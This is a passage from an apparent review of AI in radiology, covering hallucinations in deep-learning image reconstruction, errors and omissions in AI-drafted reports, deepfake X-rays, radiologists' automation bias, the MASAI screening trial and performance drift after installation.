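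The images with hallucinations had high scores on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which the organisers used to choose the finalists. SSIM compares two images in small windows and averages the results, and a score of 1 means that they are identical. For example, if an image is 320 pixels square and each window is 7 pixels square, a lesion 5 pixels square touches only 121 of nearly 100,000 windows. If the similarity fell to zero in all of them, the average would drop by about 0.001. SSIM was still a fair guide to overall quality, and in 16 of the 18 cases the finalist with the highest score also got the radiologists' best rating.

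The radiologists could identify these errors because they could compare the reconstruction with the complete scan. A hospital that shortens a scan never records a complete one. *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) calls expert review of the images the best current defence against hallucinations, but an expert who sees only the reconstruction can catch only the hallucinations that look implausible. An earlier scan of the same patient may help, though not with a lesion that has appeared since.

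### Reconstruction products in hospitals

GE Healthcare's TrueFidelity became the first commercial deep-learning reconstruction product in 2019, according to *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images*. The major MRI manufacturers now offer similar software for routine use, as *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* reports.

The published evidence on these products says little about hallucinations. Fransen, Roest and colleagues (2025), in *The scientific evidence of commercial AI products for MRI acceleration*, found 14 products at two large radiology conferences. Four had no peer-reviewed study of their clinical performance. For the other ten, the reviewers selected 21 articles, of which nine mentioned the risk of hallucinations and none analysed it. No article evaluated a product prospectively in more than 100 patients, which is too few to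 rule out a rare error. If 100 scans contain no hallucination, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent, or 300 scans a year at a hospital that does 10,000. (The review covered articles up to June 2024 and at most three per product, and manufacturers may hold unpublished data.)

In most studies, radiologists rate how good the images look, which is a poor substitute for measuring what they can find in them. One product in the review creates an extra type of spine image from other MRI images, without a separate scan. Readers rated the visual quality of these images half a point higher on a five-point scale, but agreed with each other slightly less often about which abnormalities were present.

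*Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands*, a review from July 2025, warns that too much smoothing by deep learning reconstruction can imitate a sign of cancer in one part of the prostate and hide subtle findings near its edge. *Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT*, from February 2026, predicts problems where training data were sparse and says the software may underperform when, for example, a patient has metal in the body.

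The risk depends on how much the software has to fill in. *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, from September 2026, cites studies in which AI reconstruction preserved or improved the visibility of faint lesions at moderately reduced doses. At much lower doses, small lesions could become harder to see even when overall noise measurements were good. The review therefore recommends testing whether readers can find lesions, in addition to measuring noise.

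There is also evidence of benefit. *Multidisciplinary, Clinical Assessment of Accelerated Deep-Learning MRI Protocols* reports that images taken with these protocols after brain-tumour surgery were no worse than conventional ones. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* compared two AI reconstructions, and readers generally preferred the newer one. In two patients, a reader missed a metastasis (a tumour that had spread from elsewhere) on the older reconstruction and found it on the newer one. This is a good argument for the newer software, but also a warning, because a hospital with only the older version would have had no sign that a metastasis had been missed.

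A hospital could easily leave image reconstruction off its list of AI tools, since the software comes with the scanner and raises no alerts. The American practice parameter on imaging AI also excludes reconstruction.

### Errors in a drafted report

A vision-language model writes a report by turning the scan into numerical features, then predicting the text one piece at a time from those features and the words so far. The model in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) also receives the reason for the examination, one earlier study for comparison, and the name of the radiologist who will sign the report. Vision-language models can write fluent sentences that the image does not support.

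*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) distinguishes commission errors, where a report includes unsupported findings, from omission errors, where it leaves out relevant ones. A draft can also describe a real finding incorrectly. The work needed to catch an error depends on its type, as these invented examples show.

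| Error in the draft | Example | How the radiologist could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented finding | A nodule in the right upper lung that isn't there | Look at the right upper lung |
| Wrong side | Fluid around the left lung instead of the right | Look at both lungs |
| Wrong size | 6 mm for a nodule that measures 9 mm | Measure the nodule again |
| Wrong comparison | "Unchanged" for a nodule that has grown | Open the earlier scan and measure both |
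| Omitted finding | No mention of a nodule | Search the whole scan |

Unlike the first four errors, an omission leaves no sentence that the radiologist can check against a particular place in the image. To find it, the radiologist has to read the scan as if there were no draft, which uses up much of the time that the draft was meant to save. Automation bias also makes a thorough search less likely. The draft may even contain a reassuring sentence where the finding should be. Huang and colleagues ran their model in the background to flag unexpected cases of pneumothorax that needed a call to the treating doctors. It missed nine of 33. The radiologists had described eight of the nine as small, suspected or uncertain, while the drafts stated that there was no significant pneumothorax.

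A model can also learn to leave out findings that its training reports left out, such as an enlarged heart in some MIMIC-CXR reports. The omission does no harm to patients whose condition everyone already knows about, but the model may not be able to distinguish them from other patients.

Careful readers can miss even errors that are visible in the text. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, from April 2026, radiologists checked 100 reports containing 64 errors. Individual radiologists found between 42 and 87 percent of the errors in X-ray reports and between 27 and 70 percent of those in CT and MRI reports. In *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, from August 2026, radiologists found about 80 percent of the errors. These radiologists knew they were looking for errors, so the rates in a busy reading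 room could be lower.

### Time saved and errors found

The best evidence from daily practice comes from Huang and colleagues, who installed their model in a 12-hospital system in the American Midwest. They compared 11,980 X-ray readings that used an AI draft with 11,980 earlier readings by the same radiologists. The average time fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5 percent, though the margin of error for the reduction runs from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had used a draft and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without.

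These results are encouraging, but neither safety measure is sensitive to rare omissions. An error can be corrected only after somebody notices it. The peer review covered 400 reports of each kind, too few for a simple comparison of counts to rule out chance even if serious errors had risen from 12 reports to 20. The researchers also did not assign the drafts at random. However, the radiologists evidently did not just sign the drafts, since their edits typically amounted to 31 percent of the draft's word count for chest X-rays and 63 percent for other X-rays.

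In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), two junior radiologists separately reported each patient's chest X-ray, one of them starting from an AI draft. At least three of the expert evaluators preferred the AI-assisted report in 52.7 percent of cases. A senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital issued them, which may be an important safeguard. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), senior radiologists and residents both rated the original reports above the AI versions, but the gap was larger among the seniors. The paper suggests that experienced radiologists may be better at spotting the AI's errors. If so, trainees are the least able to correct an AI draft, though they might gain the most from one.

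The wider literature is weak. Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies of AI report generation in imaging and related fields, published up to May 2026, and judged none to be at low risk of bias. They couldn't combine the results because no two studies measured the same outcome in a comparable way. In one chest X-ray study, experts accepted 70.5 percent of AI reports and 73.3 percent of radiologists' reports. The rate of missed findings was 18.5 percent for the AI and 17.8 percent for the radiologists. Since the two rates were so close, the important question is whether a radiologist given a draft still notices findings missing from it. The effect on time varied. AI assistance cut the reading time for brain MRI from 61 to 53 seconds, but having AI draft the report's conclusions increased editing time.

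*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, from September 2026, cites a review of nine studies that found hallucinations in 44 percent, misdiagnoses in 55 percent and missing details in 66 percent. These figures are probably the shares of studies that found each problem at all, not the error rates of AI reports, because they match four, five and six out of nine.

Developers' own reports need similar care. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study of the company's previous model, in which radiologists rated 65.4 percent of the model's drafts clinically acceptable, versus 79.6 percent of reports by radiologists. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), readers reported that AI cut the time for a CT report from 26 minutes to 13, but the developers say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation. Their survey also asked readers whether the AI had avoided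 biasing them toward wrong conclusions, but a reader who had been misled would not know.

### Mosaic's results

The largest recent claims come from Mosaic Clinical Technologies, a subsidiary of the US group Radiology Partners. In a press release of November 2026, the company said it had tested its vision-language models on 237,905 CT and X-ray examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. Across 50 conditions, the models produced about 40 percent more confirmed findings on average. The company calls this the enhanced detection rate and apparently measures it against the findings in the original reports. For example, if the reports listed 100 fractures and the models' drafts contained 40 others that experts confirmed, the rate would be 40 percent.

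This figure doesn't measure how often the drafts omitted something. A model could reach 40 percent whether it also found all 100 of the original fractures or missed 30 of them, and the press release doesn't report how many of the radiologists' findings were missing from the drafts. The release does give error rates, which partly answer the question. Experts judged 91.2 percent of the chest X-ray drafts free of errors, compared with 83.0 percent of the original reports. For X-rays of the abdomen, bones and joints, 3.7 percent of the drafts had a clinically significant error, compared with 6.5 percent of the originals.

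For the detection figures, the expert panels reviewed cases in which the draft, the original report or both had flagged a finding. The figures therefore exclude lesions that both missed, and a radiologist working from a draft is most likely to miss these lesions too. Some of the extra findings may be ones that the radiologists saw and chose not to mention.

The company says radiologists who used the drafts were 27 percent more efficient on CT and 31 percent more efficient on X-rays than they had been before. *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026) reports a lower CT figure of 20 percent from Nina Kottler, now Mosaic's chief medical AI officer. The press release's only information about the quality of the reports radiologists sign after editing a draft is a company director's statement that early monitoring is encouraging.

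The FDA has not authorised the models for sale, and radiologists use them under a research protocol. By 22 October 2026, the models had drafted reports for nearly 8 million examinations and were adding more than 37,000 a day. The published rate of significant errors, 3.7 percent, covers only some X-rays. If it held for all examinations, radiologists would have to catch about 1,400 faulty drafts a day. They might well make more errors than that without AI, but that would not show how many of the AI's errors they catch.

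### Scans of nobody

A generative model can also produce the scan itself. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), from the Radiological Society of North America, summarises an experiment in which seventeen radiologists from six countries looked at 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. In the part of the study that used ChatGPT images, the researchers first asked the radiologists to rate technical quality, without revealing the purpose, and then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual. Only 41 percent recognised that some images were AI-generated. Once they knew, they told real from synthetic correctly 75 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Radiologists with more years of experience did no better. According to a summary in the urgent-care journal JUCM, their diagnoses were about 92 percent accurate on both real and synthetic images, so a fake can lead a competent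 radiologist to confidently diagnose a disease that no patient has.

Images from newer generators appear to be harder to detect. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, showed four radiologists a mixture of real chest X-rays and images from two general-purpose models. The radiologists recognised 45.0 percent of the synthetic images, ranging from 30 to 64 percent depending on the model and the way it produced the image. They also called 7.6 percent of the real X-rays synthetic. The radiologists did better when they saw a fake they had missed beside a real X-ray with the same disease, but a hospital that receives a single suspicious image has no such pair.

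Radiologists could not protect an image archive by inspecting it by eye, even if they had the time. If 100 of 100,000 X-rays were fake and radiologists judged them as accurately as the radiologists in the study did, they would find 45 of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 7,600 real scans. Only one suspicion in 170 would be correct.

Both studies used images that researchers had made for the purpose, and neither shows that fake scans are common in hospitals. Mickael Tordjman, who led the first study, worries about fraud, such as a lawsuit over a fabricated fracture, and about intruders who put false images into a hospital's network to change patients' diagnoses. Wang and colleagues add that unlabelled synthetic scans could contaminate research datasets. A tampered scan of a real patient may be harder to recognise than a wholly synthetic one, because most of the image is genuine.

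The proposed protections therefore don't rely on people spotting fake or altered images by eye. Wang and colleagues call for clear labels on synthetic images and records of where each image came from. RSNA describes invisible watermarks, which embed ownership or identity data in the image, and cryptographic signatures linked to the technologist who takes the scan. A signature is a code calculated from the image file and a secret key. If anyone alters the file afterwards, the code no longer matches.

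A hospital would still need a rule for older scans and scans from hospitals that don't sign their images, because a missing signature doesn't prove that a scan is false. A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since it was signed, so a scan would pass the check even if reconstruction software had erased a lesion before the file was signed.

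## Why a radiologist's review does not reliably catch AI errors

Most hospitals that use AI tools rely on a radiologist to catch the tools' mistakes. The usual argument for this is based on error rates. Suppose a tool misses 10 percent of cancers and a radiologist working alone also misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are independent, the radiologist finds 90 percent of the cancers the tool misses, and together they miss only 1 percent of all cancers.

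Now suppose that the radiologist goes along with the tool in half of the cases where it misses a cancer. Of 1,000 cancers, the tool misses 100. The radiologist accepts the false all-clear for 50 of them and reads the other 50 as carefully as ever, missing 5. Together they miss 55, or 5.5 percent, and even a radiologist who made no mistakes on the second 50 would leave the figure at 5 percent. More generally,

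joint miss rate = a × (f + (1 − f) × r)

where a is the tool's miss rate, r is the radiologist's, and f is the share of the tool's misses in which the radiologist simply follows it. If f is 0, the errors are independent and the result is a × r. If f is 1, the result is a, and the review catches nothing.

This radiologist would have missed 10 percent alone, so 5.5 percent is an improvement, assuming the radiologist accepts all the tool's correct alarms. A department could find more cancers after installing the tool even though its radiologists fail to catch more than five times as many of the tool's misses as everyone believes. Studies of AI and radiologists often seem to contradict each other because some measure the overall gain and others measure what happens when the tool is wrong.

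The radiologist and the tool can miss the same cancers even if the radiologist never sees the tool's output, because some cancers are hard for both to detect. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 cancers are easy and that the radiologist and the tool each miss 2.5 percent of them. The other 200 are hard, and each misses 40 percent. Each still misses 100 cancers in total, but about 32 of the hard ones are missed by both. The joint miss rate is then just over 3 percent, about three times the 1 percent expected if their errors were independent.

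### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on the BI-RADS scale, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps doctors decide on the next step. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

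According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), when the AI's suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7 percent of the mammograms, moderately experienced ones for 81.3 percent and very experienced ones for 82.3 percent. When the suggestion was wrong, the figures were 19.8, 24.8 and 45.5 percent. The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, but it had only five members, while the other groups had 11 each. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the rest to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category, which can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

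The experiment can't quite show that bad advice caused these large drops because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not compare the results with reading without AI. If the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions happened to be harder, the radiologists would have done worse on them anyway. The researchers also supplied the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI system, and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, far more than a hospital would tolerate. It isn't clear whether this setup overstates or understates the effect. Readers who see many errors have more chances to become suspicious, so a tool that is nearly always right might make them less vigilant. On the other hand, people may take less care in an experiment than with a patient.

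Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with prompts from a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the prompts to 39 percent with them.

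Alone, they missed 29 percent of these cancers, and with the tool they missed 61 percent. The formula above would give that increase if they had followed the tool in roughly 45 percent of its misses and read the rest as before. That share is close to the half in the invented example.

False alarms had the opposite effect. On 14 normal mammograms where the tool had marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it when they read alone, but only two did with the tool. The tool had placed three prompts on it, with suspicion scores between 10 and 35 percent, and these low scores may have reassured the readers. If so, they were still deferring to the tool, although in this case it improved their accuracy.

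Taib and colleagues deliberately chose many cases that the tool got wrong, including 14 of the 40 cancers. Every reader used the tool in the second round, so practice or boredom could have contributed to the results. They call the study a pilot. But unlike Dratsch's experiment, it shows experienced readers missing cancers that they had found without the tool.

### How far experience protects

Experienced radiologists are somewhat harder to mislead. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists read 20 MRI scans of the brain's arteries with and without a commercial tool that marks aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). The tool raised at least one false alarm on half of the scans. When using it, the least experienced readers often became suspicious of healthy arteries that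 they had rated as clear without it, and their recommendations for a follow-up MRI rose from 9 to 21. The three specialists in brain imaging hardly changed their assessments.

The tool also helped the least experienced readers most. Their sensitivity for aneurysms rose from 69 to 100 percent, while the other two groups were already above 90 percent. So the readers with the best reason to use the tool were also the ones it misled. The researchers chose scans on which the tool had raised a correct or false alarm, so the study cannot show how the specialists would do when the tool overlooks an aneurysm.

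Two other studies included people still in training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a cancer risk supposedly estimated by AI. The residents saw no images, so the study tested their decisions but not how well they read scans. When the estimate was wrong for a patient with cancer, early-stage residents chose the right management in 48 percent of cases, compared with 92 percent when it was right. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, recruited 94 student and qualified radiographers to look for abnormalities on X-rays of arms and hands. The model was correct on only 12 of the 21 examinations. The participants took part online in 2021,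 many on a phone, and their accuracy was poor throughout.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* summarises a study in which Filippo Pesapane's team at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested subtler errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly changed 30 percent of the AI's recommendations by one category, making them wrong without looking absurd.

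| Study | Wrong advice | Least experienced readers | Most experienced readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Wrong BI-RADS category | 20% correct, against 80% with right advice | 46% correct, against 82% with right advice |
| Pesapane's team, in AuntMinnieEurope | Category wrong by one step | Followed it in 42% of cases | Followed it in 30% of cases |
| Kim and colleagues | False aneurysm alarm | Rated the artery clear in 23% of readings, against 63% without AI | 63% with and without AI |
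| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Wrong cancer risk | 45% chose the right management, against 77% with right advice | 89%, against 91% with right advice |
| Rainey and colleagues | Wrong diagnosis | Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points | Qualified radiographers' accuracy fell by 4.3 points |

Experienced readers do better in every row, but in the first two rows they are still often wrong. The size of the error may be one reason. The false risk estimates shown to the residents differed from the correct ones by 33 to 80 percentage points, and a senior resident can see that a woman with an obviously malignant lump doesn't have a low risk. Kim's false alarms were mostly loops and branching points in normal arteries, which specialists will have seen many times. A category that is wrong by one step is much harder for an expert to recognise as an error. If this is right, experience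 protects less against plausible errors than against errors an expert would find odd. The samples are tiny, though, with two highly experienced readers in Milan and three in Kim's study.

Some radiologists follow a tool without believing it. Two of Kim's readers said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI alarm for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another pointed out that a doctor who hears of an AI finding wants the radiologist to justify disagreeing with it. More training in reading scans would not change these pressures.

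### Time, rare disease and divided attention

The readers in these experiments had a fixed set of scans and knew they were in a study. In a reading room, radiologists also have a queue of scans waiting. *Why we still miss breast cancers* lists fatigue, time pressure and interruptions among the reasons radiologists overlook visible tumours. It recommends AI as a second reader partly because software doesn't get tired, but hospitals also buy AI to save time. In Kim's study, the average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds with the aneurysm tool, and readers might otherwise have spent some of those 43 seconds searching the rest of the arteries. Many readers assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the tool to miss very little, and worried less about aneurysms it might overlook. They also said that having the tool encourages complacency.

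People miss a larger share of targets as the targets become rarer, Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School told Diagnostic Imaging (2025). He put the prevalence of breast cancer in a North American screening population at about 0.4 percent. If a tool with 90 percent sensitivity and specificity checked 10,000 such women, it would leave 8,968 mammograms unmarked, and four of those would show cancer. The radiologist would have to find one cancer in about every 2,200 mammograms that the tool had classified as normal. The experiments above were much easier in this respect, because the researchers made wrong advice common.

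A mark on an image also draws attention away from the rest of it. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI spent more time on the areas it had flagged and less on the remaining breast tissue. Their accuracy improved, so the shift was useful overall, but it would be less useful for a woman whose tumour was in an unflagged area. Radiologists can miss large things when concentrating on something else. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment, without AI, in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. About 83 percent of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla in the last scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule.

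Heat maps can show a radiologist that a tool reacted to a shoulder or a corner marker, so that the radiologist can reject its answer, but evidence that they help is mixed. In Milan, adding heat maps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong recommendations, from 36.1 to 17.8 percent, when the AI's advice came first. In Rainey's study, participants saw the heat map before the model's diagnosis, and their accuracy on X-rays with an abnormality fell from about 66 to 58 percent. It rose to 72 percent only after they saw the diagnosis. In Dratsch's experiment, radiologists followed wrong suggestions even though the display included a heat map.

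Another reason for caution about the Milan result is that the researchers altered the recommendations but apparently left the heat maps as the model had produced them. A radiologist might have noticed that the map didn't match the advice, but there would be no such mismatch when a model is really mistaken and its map and answer agree. Every reader also saw the heat maps last. When a tool misses a tumour, the heat map may highlight something else, or nothing in particular, which gives the radiologist no reason to look where the tumour is.

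### Loss of skill

If radiologists search less because a tool searches for them, they may gradually become worse at searching. The most direct evidence comes from outside radiology, in colonoscopy, where a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which an AI tool raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. In a separate study, after doctors had begun to use AI routinely, the detection rate in colonoscopies done without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

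That is a loss of about a fifth, but the second study compared two periods without assigning doctors at random, so the patients or workload might also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a warning sign that needs better evidence. Colonoscopy also differs from radiology because a radiologist can look at a stored image again.

A radiologist's loss of skill might reduce the number of AI errors caught by less than expected. If the radiologist in the opening example went from missing 10 percent of cancers alone to missing 15 percent, the joint miss rate would rise only from 5.5 to 5.75 percent, because most joint misses come from following the tool. The loss would matter more when the tool was out of service, because the radiologist would then miss 15 percent of cancers instead of 10. But less skilled readers may also follow the tool more often, as the trainees in the table did, and a trainee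 who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. AuntMinnie quotes an editorial on Taib's study in which Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, asks for particular care in preparing residents and for research on how automation bias affects learning.

### The MASAI trial

Even so, cancer detection improved when radiologists relied on AI in the best trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the tool first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, with the tool's output as an aid. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, about 90 percent of the mammograms went to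 a single radiologist.

The trial's main results appeared in the Lancet journals. An interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. According to Sánchez, the later analyses were clearer.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
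| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) is the final analysis of a trial in which radiologists' reading workload was 44 percent lower in the AI group. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, are the most important measure of hidden harm because some of them are tumours that the readers missed. The rates amount to about 82 women with AI and 93 without, based on the group sizes given in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial met its aim of showing that AI was not meaningfully worse on this measure, but it did not show that AI was better, since the results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval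 cancers to 18 percent more.

Results from routine use are similar. In Denmark's national programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings with AI, while the false-positive rate fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent. In PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. These studies did not assign women at random, but experiments with six to 27 readers seem a weak reason to dismiss three large programmes. MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so nobody yet knows whether finding the extra cancers will save lives. It also did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused trouble.

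Radiologists don't always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader reviewed a first opinion from either an AI tool or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion had come from the AI. Perhaps radiologists doubt a machine more readily than a colleague. They also dismissed a few of the AI's correct alarms, and final accuracy was lower with AI (80.8 percent, against 85.0 percent with a human first opinion) because the tool raised too many false alarms.

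### A better average with hidden losses

MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening programme. Its results do not show how often a radiologist cleared a woman with cancer because the tool had given her a low score. Those cases are among the AI group's 82 interval cancers, which also include tumours that weren't visible or hadn't yet grown at screening.

The sensitivities in the table mean that, of every 1,000 women with cancer, standard reading finds 738 and AI-supported reading finds 805, a gain of 67. The AI might have helped find 67 more cancers without causing any to be missed, or it might have helped find 147 that two radiologists would have missed and caused a single radiologist to miss 80 that a second one would have caught. The trial cannot show which happened because no woman went through both procedures. If the 80 missed cancers shared a feature, such as an unusual tumour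 type, women with that feature would be worse off even though the programme had improved for women as a whole.

In MASAI, women in the AI group had fewer interval cancers of the generally more aggressive types (43, against 59) and fewer that were already large or advanced (38, against 48). It is therefore unlikely that screening with AI missed many more dangerous cancers without anyone noticing, at least among the types the researchers counted. The results are weaker evidence for smaller groups, or for hospitals that use a different tool.

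Prioritisation tools, such as those for chest X-rays in the LungIMPACT trial, can also hide harm to some patients. They change the order in which radiologists read images, so a natural measure of success is how long patients with cancer wait. Suppose that 100 X-rays are in a queue, 10 of them show lung cancer, and radiologists normally read them in random order. The average position of a patient with cancer is then 50.5. A tool moves 20 X-rays to the front, including nine of the ten with cancer. These nine now have an average position of 10.5, and the average for all ten patients falls to 15.5. However, the tenth patient's average position rises from 50.5 to 60.5, so on average she waits longer than she would have without the tool. The radiologist who finally opens her X-ray may also have inferred from its place in the queue that it is not urgent.

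### Reading first, showing uncertainty and training

Having radiologists form an opinion before they see the AI's is the most obvious remedy, but it did not solve the problem in the Milan study. Radiologists who saw the advice first followed wrong recommendations in 65 of 180 cases (36.1 percent). When they read the mammogram first, they revised their opinion towards the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 (33.9 percent). The two figures may not be quite comparable, since the second is supposed to count only changes from a correct first impression. Rainey's participants also gave an opinion first, and they still lost accuracy when the model was wrong.

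Seeing the AI's output after a first assessment can also reassure readers without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents reassessed mammograms with AI output and gave reasons for any change. Some changed the category because the AI output showed something they had overlooked, but when residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

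Reading the scan first has another advantage if the radiologist writes down that first opinion, as Pesapane recommends. The hospital can then see which opinions changed after the radiologist saw the tool's output and, once the patient's true diagnosis is known, whether the changes were for the better. Without this record, a high rate of agreement could mean either that the tool is good or that radiologists have stopped disagreeing with it. However, a radiologist who has already read the whole scan saves little time by using a tool meant to shorten the reading, and reading first is impossible with a triage tool, which ranks scans before anyone reads them.

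A stricter version hides the AI's result from the radiologists until they have finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, that did this with two radiologists reading each mammogram. Any mammogram with an AI score above a set level went to a consensus meeting, even if neither radiologist had marked it. This protects the independence that the opening calculation assumes, at least until the meeting, where radiologists can still accept a false alarm or dismiss a correct one. It also means more meetings. When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists in the same project, screening found about as many cancers, but 38 percent more cases needed discussion.

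Another approach is to show how uncertain the tool is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes research that Manisha Bahl, a radiologist at Harvard, and her colleagues presented at the RSNA conference in December 2026. Their software classifies each mammogram result as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain, and radiologists should use their own judgement when it is uncertain. Average sensitivity was 95 percent with this system (the article's summary gives 93), 73.3 percent with ordinary AI and 61.7 percent without AI. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly.

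The gain is large, but the mammograms can't have been typical of screening. About a third of the women whom the unassisted readers cleared had cancer, whereas in a screening programme the share would be far below 1 percent. Bahl calls for larger studies and tests on varied screening populations.

The method also depends on the tool being uncertain when it is wrong. In the opening example, the tool misses 100 cancers and the radiologist misses 55 of them. Suppose that radiologists ignore the tool in the uncertain zone but, because they trust the other labels more, follow it in 80 percent of its misses elsewhere. If the tool labels 60 of the 100 as uncertain, the radiologists miss about 39. If it labels only 20 as uncertain, they miss about 68, which is more than the 55 they miss without labels. In one of Rainey's cases, the model was wrong but highly confident, rating an abnormal X-ray as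 normal with 99.3 percent confidence. A model that relies on a shortcut may be especially confident, because the shortcut worked well in training.

The remaining proposal is to teach radiologists how the tools fail. Pesapane suggests teaching from cases where the human and the AI disagreed, and Dratsch suggests explaining how a system reaches its results and making sure that users feel accountable for their decisions. The little direct evidence is discouraging. Sánchez cites a randomised trial from outside radiology in which a model's wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy. The residents who resisted wrong advice when judging written breast cases had completed a rotation in breast radiology, so knowledge of breast disease, rather than of AI, may have protected them.

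General warnings are probably not enough, because they don't identify which answers to doubt. Trust in the AI fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 during Rainey's study. This was sensible, since the model was wrong nearly half the time, but lower trust overall does not help anyone recognise the wrong answers. Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions and Kim's with five correct detections, and a manufacturer's demonstration could easily give the same first impression. A hospital could also show its radiologists examples of the tool's misses, preferably from the hospital's own scans. This might help more than a general warning, although it would only cover failures that somebody had already found.

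## How performance changes after installation and why reported harm comes too late

Radiologists who study an AI tool's past misses learn how the tool performed when those misses were collected. Since then, the hospital may have replaced a scanner, begun to see different patients or installed a new version of the tool. Drift is any change over time in the inputs, outputs or accuracy of an installed AI tool. It isn't always harmful, and its effect depends on what has changed. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review from November 2026, cites a study in which 91 percent of 128 combinations of model and dataset got worse over time, but warns that this figure doesn't predict how many medical tools will get worse.

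### New machines and settings

A breast-screening service in Scotland tested a commercial AI tool on three years of stored mammograms. During that period, four of its five X-ray machines received a software upgrade, each on a different date, while the AI tool stayed the same. The tool would have recalled 8 to 13 percent of women before the upgrades, depending on the month, and 24 to 39 percent after them. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed, so the new images evidently didn't look unusual to people. The researchers used the image headers to trace the problem to the upgrades, and the tool needed a separate cut-off for each software version.

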